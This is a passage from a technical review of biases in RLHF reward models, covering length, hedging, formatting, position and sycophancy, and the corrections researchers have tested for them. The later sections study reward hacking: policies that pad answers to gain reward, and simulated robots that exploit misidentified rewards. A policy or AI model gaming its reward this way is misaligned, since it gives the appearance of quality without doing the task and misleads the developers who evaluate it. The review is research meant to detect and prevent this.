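$$\lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

where $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are by finding the smooth function whose averages under them differ most. With a suitable choice of functions, it is zero only if the distributions are identical. This penalty pushes towards overall independence. In a conditional version, Wang and colleagues apply it separately to the preferred answers and to the rejected ones.

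Like CausalRM's length test, the penalty compares scores across prompts. A model can therefore reduce the penalty by lowering all scores on prompts that call for long answers, while still scoring the longer answer to each prompt higher.

To test sycophancy, Wang and colleagues put "Yes, you are right." at the start of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. They trained a policy against each reward model, sampled 50 answers to each test prompt, and measured how often all 50 contained the phrase. This happened on 93% of prompts with the ordinary reward model, 63% with the overall penalty and 20% with the conditional penalty.

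The theory predicts this order. The researchers planted the phrase according to the label, so the label influenced the text and conditional independence is the right condition. A score that recognizes the preferred answers can't satisfy overall independence, because 80% of the answers with the phrase are preferred, compared with only 20% of those without it.

But the improvement may be smaller than it looks. If every answer had the same independent chance of containing the phrase, a 99.8% chance would produce the 93% figure and a 96.8% chance would produce the 20% figure. The chance probably varies between prompts, so the true average for the conditional version could be anywhere from 20% to nearly 100%. Also, in the published prompt template the user suggests the correct answer, so "Yes, you are right" is true. The test therefore measures how well the penalty suppresses a stock phrase, but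 not whether the policy stops endorsing mistakes.

In another experiment, the policy had to classify reviews as positive or negative, and every positive training example mentioned a particular concept, such as music in film reviews. The table gives the policy's accuracy on reviews that mention the concept, followed by the size of its bias (zero is best), both averaged over three concepts.

| Reviews | Ordinary | Overall penalty | Conditional penalty |
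|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70%, 13.9 | 98%, 3.8 | 99%, 0.6 |
| Films (IMDB) | 74%, 18.2 | 88%, 11.7 | 58%, 6.2 |
| Shoes (Amazon) | 67%, 9.9 | 65%, 2.3 | 82%, 1.8 |

On film reviews, the conditional version had the smallest bias but lost 16 points of accuracy, while the overall version gained 14. In principle, overall independence need not reduce accuracy here, because each review appears once with the right classification and once with the wrong one, so the concept is equally common among preferred and rejected answers. In such balanced data, conditional independence implies overall independence, so it is the stricter condition. Wang and colleagues leave the trade-off to future work. Part of the low bias on films may reflect poor classification, since a policy that guessed at random would also have no bias.

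They also tested length. As they increased $\lambda$, the reward models ranked shorter answers higher. This could be a welcome correction or the start of an unjustified deduction like the 0.30 above, and we can't tell which from average length by rank.

### Training on edited answers

A developer can write the version of an answer that the data lacks, with one feature changed, and train on it instead of penalizing a statistical dependence. Researchers had already used this method, called counterfactual data augmentation, on text classifiers and to reduce gender bias in language models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) notes that generic edits sometimes fail because they are too similar to one another, and targets specific biases instead.

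Crome, which Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) present in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, takes a less obvious route: it edits the features that *should* matter. Its designers argue that nobody can list every spurious feature, whereas the qualities that make an answer good are few. The method works as follows:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance.
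2. It rewrites the worse answer of a pair to improve one of these qualities, or the better answer to degrade one. Each rewrite forms a new pair with its original, and the label favors the version with more of the quality.
3. Pairs of answers, both original and edited, also appear under an unrelated question with the label "tie".
4. A filter keeps the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure.
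5. The reward model trains on the original and new pairs together.

For a tie between answers with score gap $\Delta$, the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

This is smallest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 for a gap of 2.

The ties compensate for imperfect edits. Suppose the rewriting model corrects the boiling time in an answer about eggs but also adds 20 words. Training on the resulting pair rewards both the correct time and the extra words. Both versions are equally useless as answers to "How do I prune roses?", so they form a tie under that question, and the reward model is penalized if it still scores the longer one higher. But the network could reduce the loss just as much by learning to ignore length only in off-topic answers. Only experiments can show whether it also learns to ignore length in relevant ones.

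The results are encouraging. Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. These are the RewardBench accuracies for Bradley–Terry models built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2:

| Reward model | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
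| RRM | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| Crome | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

Most of the advantage over RRM comes from safety, and RRM is better on hard chat. Crome helped more with a model that takes both answers as input together, which averaged 87.8% with Crome and 82.5% with RRM. On reWordBench, which alters prompts and answers without changing their meaning, this version of Crome beat the baselines on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. When Crome and the ordinary model were each used to pick the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 rated Crome's pick better 45% of the time and the ordinary model's 22%, and the rest were ties.

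Some of this gain could come from knowledge transferred from Gemini, whose edits determine what counts as an improvement. Srivastava and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a smaller open model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, as the editor. The advantage over the ordinary model shrank from 6.6 to 4.5 points on RewardBench. Gemma is three times the size of the reward model, so transferred knowledge could still explain part of the gain. But the ties themselves clearly help, since every variant with ties was more robust than training on the quality edits alone.

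### Edits aimed at length

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to write new versions of answers, some with the same content at a different length and others with different content at about the same length. They scored the original pairs with a 3-billion-parameter reference model, then repeated the comparisons with one answer shortened or lengthened. In 47% of 49,861 pairs, more than half of the length edits reversed the model's preference, and the researchers classified those pairs as length-biased.

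They then change the labels. If the model preferred a long answer A to a short answer B, but preferred B once A was cut to B's length, the new label favors B over the shortened A. This relabeling relies heavily on the reference model. The reversal shows that the model's preference depended on length, but not that B is the better answer.

Fine-tuning on the edited data raised the reward model's accuracy from 25% to 49% on pairs from Chatbot Arena where voters preferred a much shorter answer. On the original RewardBench, accuracy went from 49% to 51%. Chance is 50% on both, so the model had lost its preference for length without showing much ability to judge content. Even so, the policy trained against it did better on AlpacaEval than a policy trained against the original reward model. Its length-corrected win rate was 37% rather than 19%, its plain win rate was 33% rather than 28%, and its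 answers were 45% shorter. Kim and colleagues don't explain how a reward model so close to chance produced this improvement.

Edits can also serve as a test during training, without becoming training examples. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) strips formatting, wordiness or stock phrases from the preferred answer and measures how much its lead over the rejected answer changes. If the lead falls from 1.5 to 0.9, the shift is 0.6 and the pair's weight in the loss drops from 1 to 0.4. An edit that reverses the preference lowers the weight further, but never below 0.1. Accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench, where style favors the wrong answer, rose from 41.3% to 50.0% with a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% with an 8-billion-parameter model.

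The smaller model's overall accuracy fell from 69.0% to 66.4% when Liu and colleagues calculated the weights once, before training, but rose to 73.1% when they recalculated them throughout training. A bad edit does less harm here than in Kim and colleagues' method because it can't create a wrong label, but it can still reduce the weight of a good example. If removing "wordiness" also removes a caveat, a reward model that responds to the missing caveat will look biased, and training will give the pair less weight.

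Length bias also affects process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *CoLD* that these models gave steps higher scores after duplication or verbose rewriting, although the reasoning stayed the same. Their remedy subtracts a length penalty and the output of a second network that learns to predict the bias, and it discourages correlation between step scores and length, rather than training on edited pairs. When choosing the best of 16 solutions by Llama-3-70B to MATH500 problems, this raised accuracy from 44.8% to 49.2% and shortened the chosen solutions by 44%. When MetaMath-Mistral-7B wrote the solutions, accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. Zheng and colleagues note that very short steps are less often correct, so even a perfect score would have some correlation with length, as in the pool of long and short answers.

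### Does an edit ever change only one feature?

Language models asked to change one feature of a text can change others too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *RATE* with film reviews full of deliberate typos. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite a review so that it no longer began with a vowel, and to change nothing else. GPT-4o also fixed the typos, and the reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the two texts directly would suggest that the reward model strongly dislikes opening vowels.

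Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting the text twice. When GPT-4o restored the opening vowel, the typos stayed corrected and the score remained at −5.6. Comparing the first rewrite with the second gives an effect of zero, as expected for an opening vowel. In tests on several leading reward models, the double rewrite gave much smaller effects of length than comparing long answers with short ones. They suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from that simpler comparison.

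Rewriting twice cancels side effects only if they are equally likely in both directions and add the same amount to the score either way. Fixing typos meets these requirements fairly well, but changing length may not. A model may add a useful example when it lengthens an answer and remove that example when it shortens the answer again. The difference in score between the two rewrites then includes the value of the example, which is counted as an effect of length.

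Crome has a similar gap between theory and practice. Its main theorem assumes that editing a quality such as clarity leaves all spurious features alone, but Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that changing quality can alter style and vice versa. This is one reason they prefer to reuse answers under an unrelated question, which requires no further editing. Yang and colleagues' CausalRM also avoids edits, by separating factors inside the model's representation, but it has no example of the same answer with only one feature changed.

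The edits that best isolate one feature replace only a few words. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention, and labeled each pair by whether the difference matters for the answer. A question about a lease should get equally good advice whoever asks it, but a medical question may need different answers for men and women. The researchers enforce invariance only where the difference is irrelevant, and apply it to the policy instead of the reward model.

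A reward model may score the same advice differently depending on whom the prompt mentions. Demir and colleagues therefore take an answer written for a man, change its gendered words (such as "he" to "she"), and score it under the woman's prompt, along with the answer written for her. Comparing the two scores cancels out anything that prompt adds to every score. The researchers report that ordinary reinforcement learning widened the differences in quality between groups, and that their methods narrowed them while preserving overall quality.

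Changing only one feature of a text may not isolate that feature inside the reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which answers that exploited a reward model's preference for length occupied almost the same region of its representation as answers that exploited its preference for flattery. A detector trained on one kind of exploit also caught the other, and a policy optimized to exploit one bias also showed more of the other. A developer who edits only length should therefore also check how the reward model's response to flattery changes.

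## Length, hedging and style: measured biases and ways to remove them

Many features besides correctness affect a reward model's scores, but only some of these effects are mistakes. An option's position in a list can be ancillary, length may add no information once the content is known, and a hedge such as "I'm not sure" can be evidence that an answer is wrong. A measured effect is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how a good reward model would behave in the same test.

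### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three data sets: human ratings of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack) and machine-made comparisons of chat replies (RLCD). The correlation between score and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Reinforcement learning then lengthened the average WebGPT answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, the researchers grouped answers into bins 20 tokens wide and measured the gain within each bin. Gains within bins made up 2% of the total on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, and the rest came from moving to longer answers.

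Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, the policy trained with this formula beat the original model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a policy trained on the learned reward. On the other two data sets, the formula's win rate was one point higher than the learned reward's. Language models judged these comparisons and may have favored long answers, but that can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight WebGPT answers from the original model gave longer texts than the formula did, and those texts won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty made the policy lengthen its answers with description instead of repetition.

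Many newer reward models have the opposite problem. Fein and colleagues had a language model write three solutions to each of a set of grade-school mathematics problems: a correct one, an incorrect one of similar length, and a wordier version of the correct one. The short solutions averaged under 185 words and the wordy ones 477. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

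| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Wordy correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, can't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of equal length, but it strongly favors wordy ones. The other four become less accurate when the correct solution is wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect.

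Fein and colleagues require that wordiness not affect the score when correctness is fixed, but they allow scores to correlate with length overall. Trying to remove the overall correlation can call for the opposite correction to the one their standard requires. On the general benchmark RewardBench 2, scores from all four newer models still correlate positively with length (0.27 to 0.47). A developer who saw only those correlations might add a length penalty, which would make the mathematics results worse.

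The mathematics test relies on a single rewrite, and a rewrite can change more than the intended feature, as Reber and colleagues showed with typos. A small language model that expands a solution to nearly three times its length may add mistakes, and a reward model that penalizes those mistakes would appear to penalize length.

### When a longer answer contains more

Length may predict preferences mainly because longer answers contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits an answer's quality into two parts. "Desirability" covers properties such as correctness and consistency, and does not depend on length. "Information mass" is the conditional entropy of the answer given the prompt, roughly the number of bits needed to specify the answer to someone who knows the question.

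Hu and colleagues tested how an answer's length and content affect its win rate, with GPT-4 as the judge. Pasting the same answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and it won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Answers full of unrelated detail also lost. Asking for more detailed answers raised the win rate, and asking for brief ones lowered it.

If this account is right, length doesn't help predict a judge's preference once the amount of information is known. But conditional entropy, the measure of information, counts everything unpredictable in an answer, whether or not the user wants it. For example, adding a history of the boiled egg to instructions for boiling one would increase it. Hu and colleagues found that a prompt asking GPT-4 for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70%.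 They interpret this as better quality, but a judge biased toward detail would produce the same result.

Recent measurements of generative judges disagree about how much length still matters. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on the benchmark MT-Bench and found a verbosity bias below 0.011 in all of them and below 0.005 in 17. It suggests that the problem has shrunk considerably since 2023, but cautions that the test used one rubric and one way of measuring length differences. *Judging the Judges* used pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Three judges had a bias of 0.24 to 0.44 towards the longer answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and a Claude model leaned towards the shorter answer at −0.12. GPT-4o and the Claude model penalized filler but still rewarded real completeness, as a judge that reads the content should. The two studies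 measure bias differently, so their numbers aren't comparable, and developers would do best to test their own judge on their own task.

### Hedging

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models also give higher scores to answers that state high confidence, whatever their quality. Fein and colleagues tested the effect of wording by comparing "The answer is 12" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12" on four multiple-choice benchmarks, for both correct and incorrect answers.

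When the correct answer was hedged and the incorrect one was direct, the models' accuracy in scoring the correct answer higher fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. When both answers were wrong, the models also favored the direct one over the hedged one in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. On school mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged wrong answer higher less than 1% of the time.

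In this test the hedge is ancillary for correctness, because the researchers added it to right and wrong answers alike, but in ordinary text it probably isn't. Suppose writers hedge 20% of their correct answers and 60% of their incorrect ones. A hedge is then 3-to-1 evidence that an answer is wrong. If half of all answers are correct and a reward model's own check is right 75% of the time, a hedge exactly cancels a favorable check. Some of the measured penalty may therefore come from a correlation that is useful in ordinary text but absent from the test, much like deference to a user who is usually right.

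A reward model that can check the answer still shouldn't ignore hedging completely. Fein and colleagues propose this order, from best to worst:

1. correct and direct
2. correct but hedged
3. incorrect but hedged
4. incorrect and direct

A hedge should lower the score of a correct answer, or at least not raise it, and should raise the score of an incorrect answer, or at least not lower it. No fixed penalty or bonus for hedging can meet both requirements, because the value of a hedge, like that of agreement, depends on whether the answer is right.

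### Position, formatting and familiar styles

Position is the clearest case of a feature to ignore, because an option should not score higher for where it appears in a list. Fein and colleagues placed the correct option at each position in turn, which made position ancillary by design. All five reward models were sensitive to it in at least some tests. When the options appeared in a sentence, Skywork-Llama-8B was 24 points more accurate on school mathematics if the correct one came first instead of last, but the order made no difference on BigBench. DeBERTa favored the last option.

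Formatting is harder to classify because some of it helps readers. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed a particular kind of formatting from answers, leaving the rest unchanged, and measured how often a model preferred the formatted version, counting ties as half. A model unaffected by the formatting would score 50%.

| Preference model | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
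|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 90% | 76% | 87% | 87% |
| Skywork-Critic (generative) | 99% | 89% | 97% | 75% |
| FsfairX (Bradley–Terry) | 96% | 69% | 15% | 65% |
| OffsetBias (Bradley–Terry) | 78% | 84% | 28% | 62% |

OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained on debiased data that did not target formatting bias. Its bias toward bold text is weaker than FsfairX's, but its bias toward lists is stronger.

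These percentages measure how consistent a preference is, not how large it is. A bonus of 0.01 for bold text would decide every comparison between otherwise identical answers, but it would almost never outweigh a difference in content. Even a small bonus can still matter in training, because adding bold text is easier than improving an answer.

Such preferences also take very little data to create. Zhang and colleagues removed every answer with a list from a training set, and the resulting reward model preferred lists 51% of the time. After they added pairs favoring lists, equal to 0.7% of the data, the rate rose to 77.5%. The training set had no other examples of lists to offset the new pairs.

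*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of style by regressing an older reward model's scores on 19 features that GPT-4 labeled in dialogues. Training on Anthropic's preference data lowered the bonus for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81 and changed harmlessness from a penalty of 0.85 to a bonus of 2.09. The regression controls only for the labeled features, so the bonus for eloquence may include the effects of other qualities of well-written answers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats exclamation marks, line breaks and the share of an answer's words that also appear in the prompt as possible sources of bias. Word overlap with the prompt, however, could easily be evidence that the answer is relevant.

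Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models prefer the style of particular language models. They measured how probable an answer was under each of ten language models, per byte of text, and subtracted the median for the other nine. A high value means the answer is unusually typical of that model. Across 4,800 answers, the absolute correlation between this value and the reward averaged about 0.1 for each reward model, but it was between 0.2 and 0.4 for some language models.

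Unlike the length test, this one doesn't hold quality fixed. All five reward models gave higher scores to answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B, perhaps because those answers were better. But being typical of Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.16 with DeBERTa's scores and −0.21 with Skywork-Llama-8B's. Quality alone can't explain opposite signs on the same answers, so at least one of these two reward models must be responding to something other than quality.

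### Length penalties and a second score

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for each word or character:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha L(y)$$

where $L$ is the length. The corrected score is uncorrelated with length if $\alpha = \mathrm{Cov}(r,L)/\mathrm{Var}(L)$, but this can be too much. In the earlier cooking example, the score was quality plus 0.005 per word. Suppose quality itself rises by 0.01 per word on average, because longer answers more often include the missing step. Removing the correlation takes a penalty of 0.015 per word, three times the undeserved bonus. An answer that spends 40 words on the missing step then loses 0.6 points, when it should lose only 0.2.

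Choosing $\alpha$ is also difficult because reward models use different scales and the policy's answers change during training. Singhal and colleagues scaled their penalty to the spread of the rewards, but in two of three settings the reward did not rise during training.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, instead build the correction into the reward model. Their network has two final layers, or heads, which give a quality score $r_Q$ and a length score $r_L$. The sum of the two has to predict the preference labels through the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Training also minimizes

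$$|\rho(r_Q, L)| - \rho(r_L, L)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation within a batch of answers. This pushes the length score towards length and the quality score away from it. Another term keeps the weights of the two heads orthogonal, and the researchers normalize those weights so that the quality head can't satisfy both terms by shrinking to zero. After training they discard the length head and use only $r_Q$.

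ODIN's quality score had a correlation of −0.03 with length, and its accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. ODIN was less accurate than the ordinary model when raters had preferred the longer answer (82.4% against 86.8%) and more accurate when they had preferred the shorter one (45.4% against 39.3%). Raters preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, so these figures imply that ODIN still scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. A reward model can therefore tend to score the longer of two answers to the same prompt higher, even when its scores have almost no correlation with length across all answers.

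GPT-4 still rated policies trained with ODIN higher than policies trained with an ordinary reward model at most response lengths, and eight student raters preferred them when the responses were similar in length.

Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to formatting. Fewer than 2% of answers used bold text, so a batch often contained none, which made the correlation unstable. The basic version reduced the preference for bold from 89% to 56%, but accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons fell from 98.3% to 84.2%. They then separated the pairs with bold text from those without it, and skipped the correlation term when a batch had none. This kept chat accuracy at 98.0% and reduced the bias by a similar amount. Deleting all pairs with bold text or lists removed 57% of the training data and produced a less accurate model.

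### Calibrating scores after training

Developers can also correct a reward model without retraining it. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a score is the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length. Their method has three steps:

1. Score a large collection of answers, which need no preference labels.
2. Estimate the average score at each length with a regression that gives more weight to answers of similar length and less to outliers.
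3. Subtract this average from each answer's score.

This is the same correction as subtracting group averages in the earlier pool of long and short answers, where it lowered a correct answer's score by 0.30 points because the answer was padded. The correction is valid only if average true quality is the same at every length, which Huang and colleagues state as an assumption.

The assumption is rarely exact, but it was apparently closer to the truth than the scores of 2024 reward models were. Calibration reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length across 33 models from 0.293 to 0.023, while a fixed length penalty reduced it only to 0.209. Combining the two raised RewardBench accuracy by 3.11 points on average, and the few models that got worse lost about a point at most. When Huang and colleagues used calibrated scores to choose training examples for Llama-3-8B, its length-corrected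 win rate was about 9.5 points higher than with the original scores.

The method, however, pools answers to different prompts, while best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose two answers to a simple question have 20 and 40 words and both score 1, and two answers to a harder question have 200 and 220 words and both score 3. The reward model has no preference for length on either question. A straight line fitted to all four points still rises by 0.011 per word, so subtracting it scores the longer answer to each question 0.22 points below the shorter one.

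Fein and colleagues found this pattern in real data, using 64 answers to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests. Calibration reduced the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, the average absolute correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and four of the five reward models now favored shorter answers.

### Length-controlled win rates

Benchmarks need a similar correction, because a policy can win comparisons by writing more. The length-corrected win rates in earlier sections come from a method that Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, developed. A judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, and a logistic regression predicts the judge's choices:

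$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta L}{s} + \psi\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general advantage, $\Delta L$ is the difference in length, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\psi\gamma_x$ adjusts for prompt difficulty. Because $\tanh$ levels off, extra length has less and less effect. Setting the length term to zero gives the model's predicted win rate if both answers were equally long.

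Suppose a model wins 60% of the time with answers one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and $\phi = 0.8$. If we ignore prompt difficulty, the log-odds of winning are 0.41, and length contributes 0.61 to them. Without length, the log-odds are −0.20, which corresponds to a win rate of 45%.

The correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. GPT-4's raw win rate ranged from 22.9% when it was asked to be concise to 64.3% when it was asked to be verbose, but its corrected rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's correlation with human rankings on Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

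The length correction can still fail when a model's bad answers are also its short ones. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left only the best ones intact. The regression attributed the losses to short length, so the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of $\phi$ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) adds that the estimate requires both long and short answers from every model (the positivity assumption again), and AlpacaEval doesn't check whether it has them.

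### Projecting out a direction

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal representation instead of its score. They collect pairs of texts that differ in one feature, such as wordy and concise versions of correct solutions, and record the network's final list of numbers $h$ for each. The difference between the two groups' averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction $p$. For every new answer, they remove the part of $h$ that lies along $p$:

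$$h' = h - (p\cdot h)\,p$$

If the final layer computes the score as $w\cdot h$, the corrected score is

$$w\cdot h' = w\cdot h - (w\cdot p)(p\cdot h)$$

This has the form of a length penalty, with the network's own measure of wordiness, $p\cdot h$, in place of the word count and $w\cdot p$ in place of $\alpha$. Since $w\cdot p$ is positive when the model rewards wordiness and negative when the model penalizes it, the same procedure can correct either bias.

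The result depends on how well the pairs isolate the feature. Suppose $h$ has two components, correctness and wordiness, with weights $w = (2, 1)$. If the pairs differ only in wordiness, the direction is $p = (0, 1)$, and removing it changes the weights to $(2, 0)$, as intended. If the wordy examples are also more often correct, the direction might be $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the weights become $(0.8, -0.6)$. The correction removes more than half of the credit for correctness and turns the bonus for wordiness into a penalty.

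Projection worked well for most models on the mathematics solutions, where both versions were correct. It reduced AllenAI-Llama-8B's loss of accuracy on wordy solutions from 25 points to 6, and DeBERTa's gain from 34 points to 1. Skywork-Llama-8B's loss fell only from 7.5 points to 5.5.

Projection reduced the average hedging penalty from 22.6 points to roughly zero. The corrected models also came closer to the proposed order. When a model could identify the correct answer, it scored the direct version higher on every benchmark, and when it couldn't, it scored the hedged version higher in 18 of 20 combinations. Projection had removed the general penalty for hedging but left the part of hedging's effect on the score that depended on correctness.

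Removing a direction completely can make a reward model worse. In another test, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each answer and measured how strongly the label a reward model preferred correlated with its correctness. Full projection raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing only half of the component didn't make any of the five models worse.

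A feature such as position can be easy to classify but hard to remove. On school mathematics, projection reduced the spread in DeBERTa's accuracy across positions from 27.7 points to 4.3, but Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's only from 17.2 to 16.0. Fein and colleagues consider model-specific style too complex for this kind of correction. Their own check doesn't clearly support this, because after they removed one direction, a linear classifier could barely detect style in four of the five models.

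They also tested for side effects on RewardBench 2, where average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction and AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 1.9 points. They report that the average is statistically no worse, but their test allows a loss of up to 5 points, which is about the spread across the top five models on the leaderboard. The test therefore rules out a large loss but not a smaller one that a developer would care about.

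Correcting the models with a direction built from the longest and shortest answers to other prompts reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length within AlpacaEval prompts from 0.10 to 0.04. For four of the five models, the corrected model's selections had a higher length-controlled win rate than the original selections. AllenAI-Llama-8B's selections got worse, winning 46%. *Reward Bias Substitution* later re-tested projection and calibration under selection pressure.

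Mathematics gives a more direct test because the selected answers are either right or wrong. When the models chose the best of 64 solutions, their average accuracy was 62.1% before projection and 62.8% after. Almost all of this gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the other four models averaged 69.4% both times. Length had little influence on those four models' choices even before projection, since their correlations between score and length within each question were between −0.02 and 0.03.

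## What happens when a policy is optimized against the corrected reward

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of prompts and answers, called the audit distribution. The policy then learns to write different answers. A summary that lost nothing important on the fixed set can fail badly on these new answers.

### Why a sufficient summary can stop working

An answer's quality depends on its text, not on who wrote it, so the full text is a sufficient summary for any policy's answers. A coarser summary groups texts together and gives each the group's average quality. If the texts in a group are all equally good, this average stays correct under any policy. In the egg example, an answer with the right time gives a firm yolk in 90% of cases, whatever else it contains. But if the texts in a group differ in quality, the average depends on how often each one occurs, which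 a new policy can change.

For a reward to survive optimization, it therefore needs a summary $s$ and a scoring rule $g$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[Q \mid s] = g(s) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{ that training can produce}$$

Data from one pool of answers can only show that this holds for that pool.

Suppose that quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and that a reward model estimates it from two clues, a content check and the answer's length (in suitable units). Each clue equals quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with variance 1. The best score is then a third of the sum of the two clues, with an error variance of 1/3. If the model ignores length, its best score is half the content check, with an error variance of 1/2.

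Suppose a policy learns to add padding that raises length by 3 and changes neither quality nor the content check. The first score rises by 1 and the second doesn't change. The policy would have to raise quality by 1.5 to gain that point without padding, which is usually much harder. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this as the most common form of reward hacking, because surface features are easier to produce than better reasoning and so optimization favors them.

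| Score | Error variance without padding | Pairs ranked correctly without padding | Pairs ranked correctly if one answer, picked at random, has padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| (check + length) / 3 | 1/3 | 80% | 68% |
| check / 2 | 1/2 | 75% | 75% |

Ignoring length makes the reward less accurate but more robust to padding. Which score is better depends on how much padding the policy adds. If it pads every answer by the same amount $d$, the first score, which uses length, has a mean squared error of $1/3 + d^2/9$. This exceeds 1/2, the error when length is ignored, once $d$ is above about 1.2. A developer who collected new labels on the policy's answers could still use length a little. If padding varied between answers with a variance of 9, the best weight on length would fall from 1/3 to 1/21.

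Selection alone doesn't cause this failure. Best-of-N selection and the formula for the ideal policy treat equally scored answers to the same prompt alike, so they don't change the mix of answers at each score. A score that gives the right average for the reference policy's answers to each prompt therefore stays right after optimization. But reward models are often trained on other writers' answers, and their estimates are least reliable for rare answers, which a small $\beta$ can make common.

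### Accurate rewards and failed robots

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), an earlier study of simulated robots, shows how large the gap can be. Tien, He and colleagues used a known true reward to label 52,326 comparisons of robot movements, trained a neural network on the labels, and then trained a policy against the network.

| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on test pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
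|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards gave the bad policies higher scores than the good ones, so weak reinforcement learning can't explain these failures. In the feeding task, the network had learned to use the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. Almost all the training movements approached the mouth from the front, where the two measures agree, so the signed distance was just as good a summary there. The policy then moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

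Deleting irrelevant features helped a lot in the reaching task, where the robot had learned to spin because speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data. It didn't help in the feeding task, because the network had misused a relevant feature, the distance to the mouth. Rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward on the training movements than rewards learned from clean labels, but further from it on the movements that the policies went on to make. Tien and colleagues also tried penalizing the policy for leaving the training distribution, but performance got even worse.

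### How a correction can move a bias elsewhere

Tien and colleagues studied uncorrected rewards. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues ask what happens when a developer removes one bias and then optimizes a policy against the corrected reward. They are concerned that the policy will exploit another bias instead.

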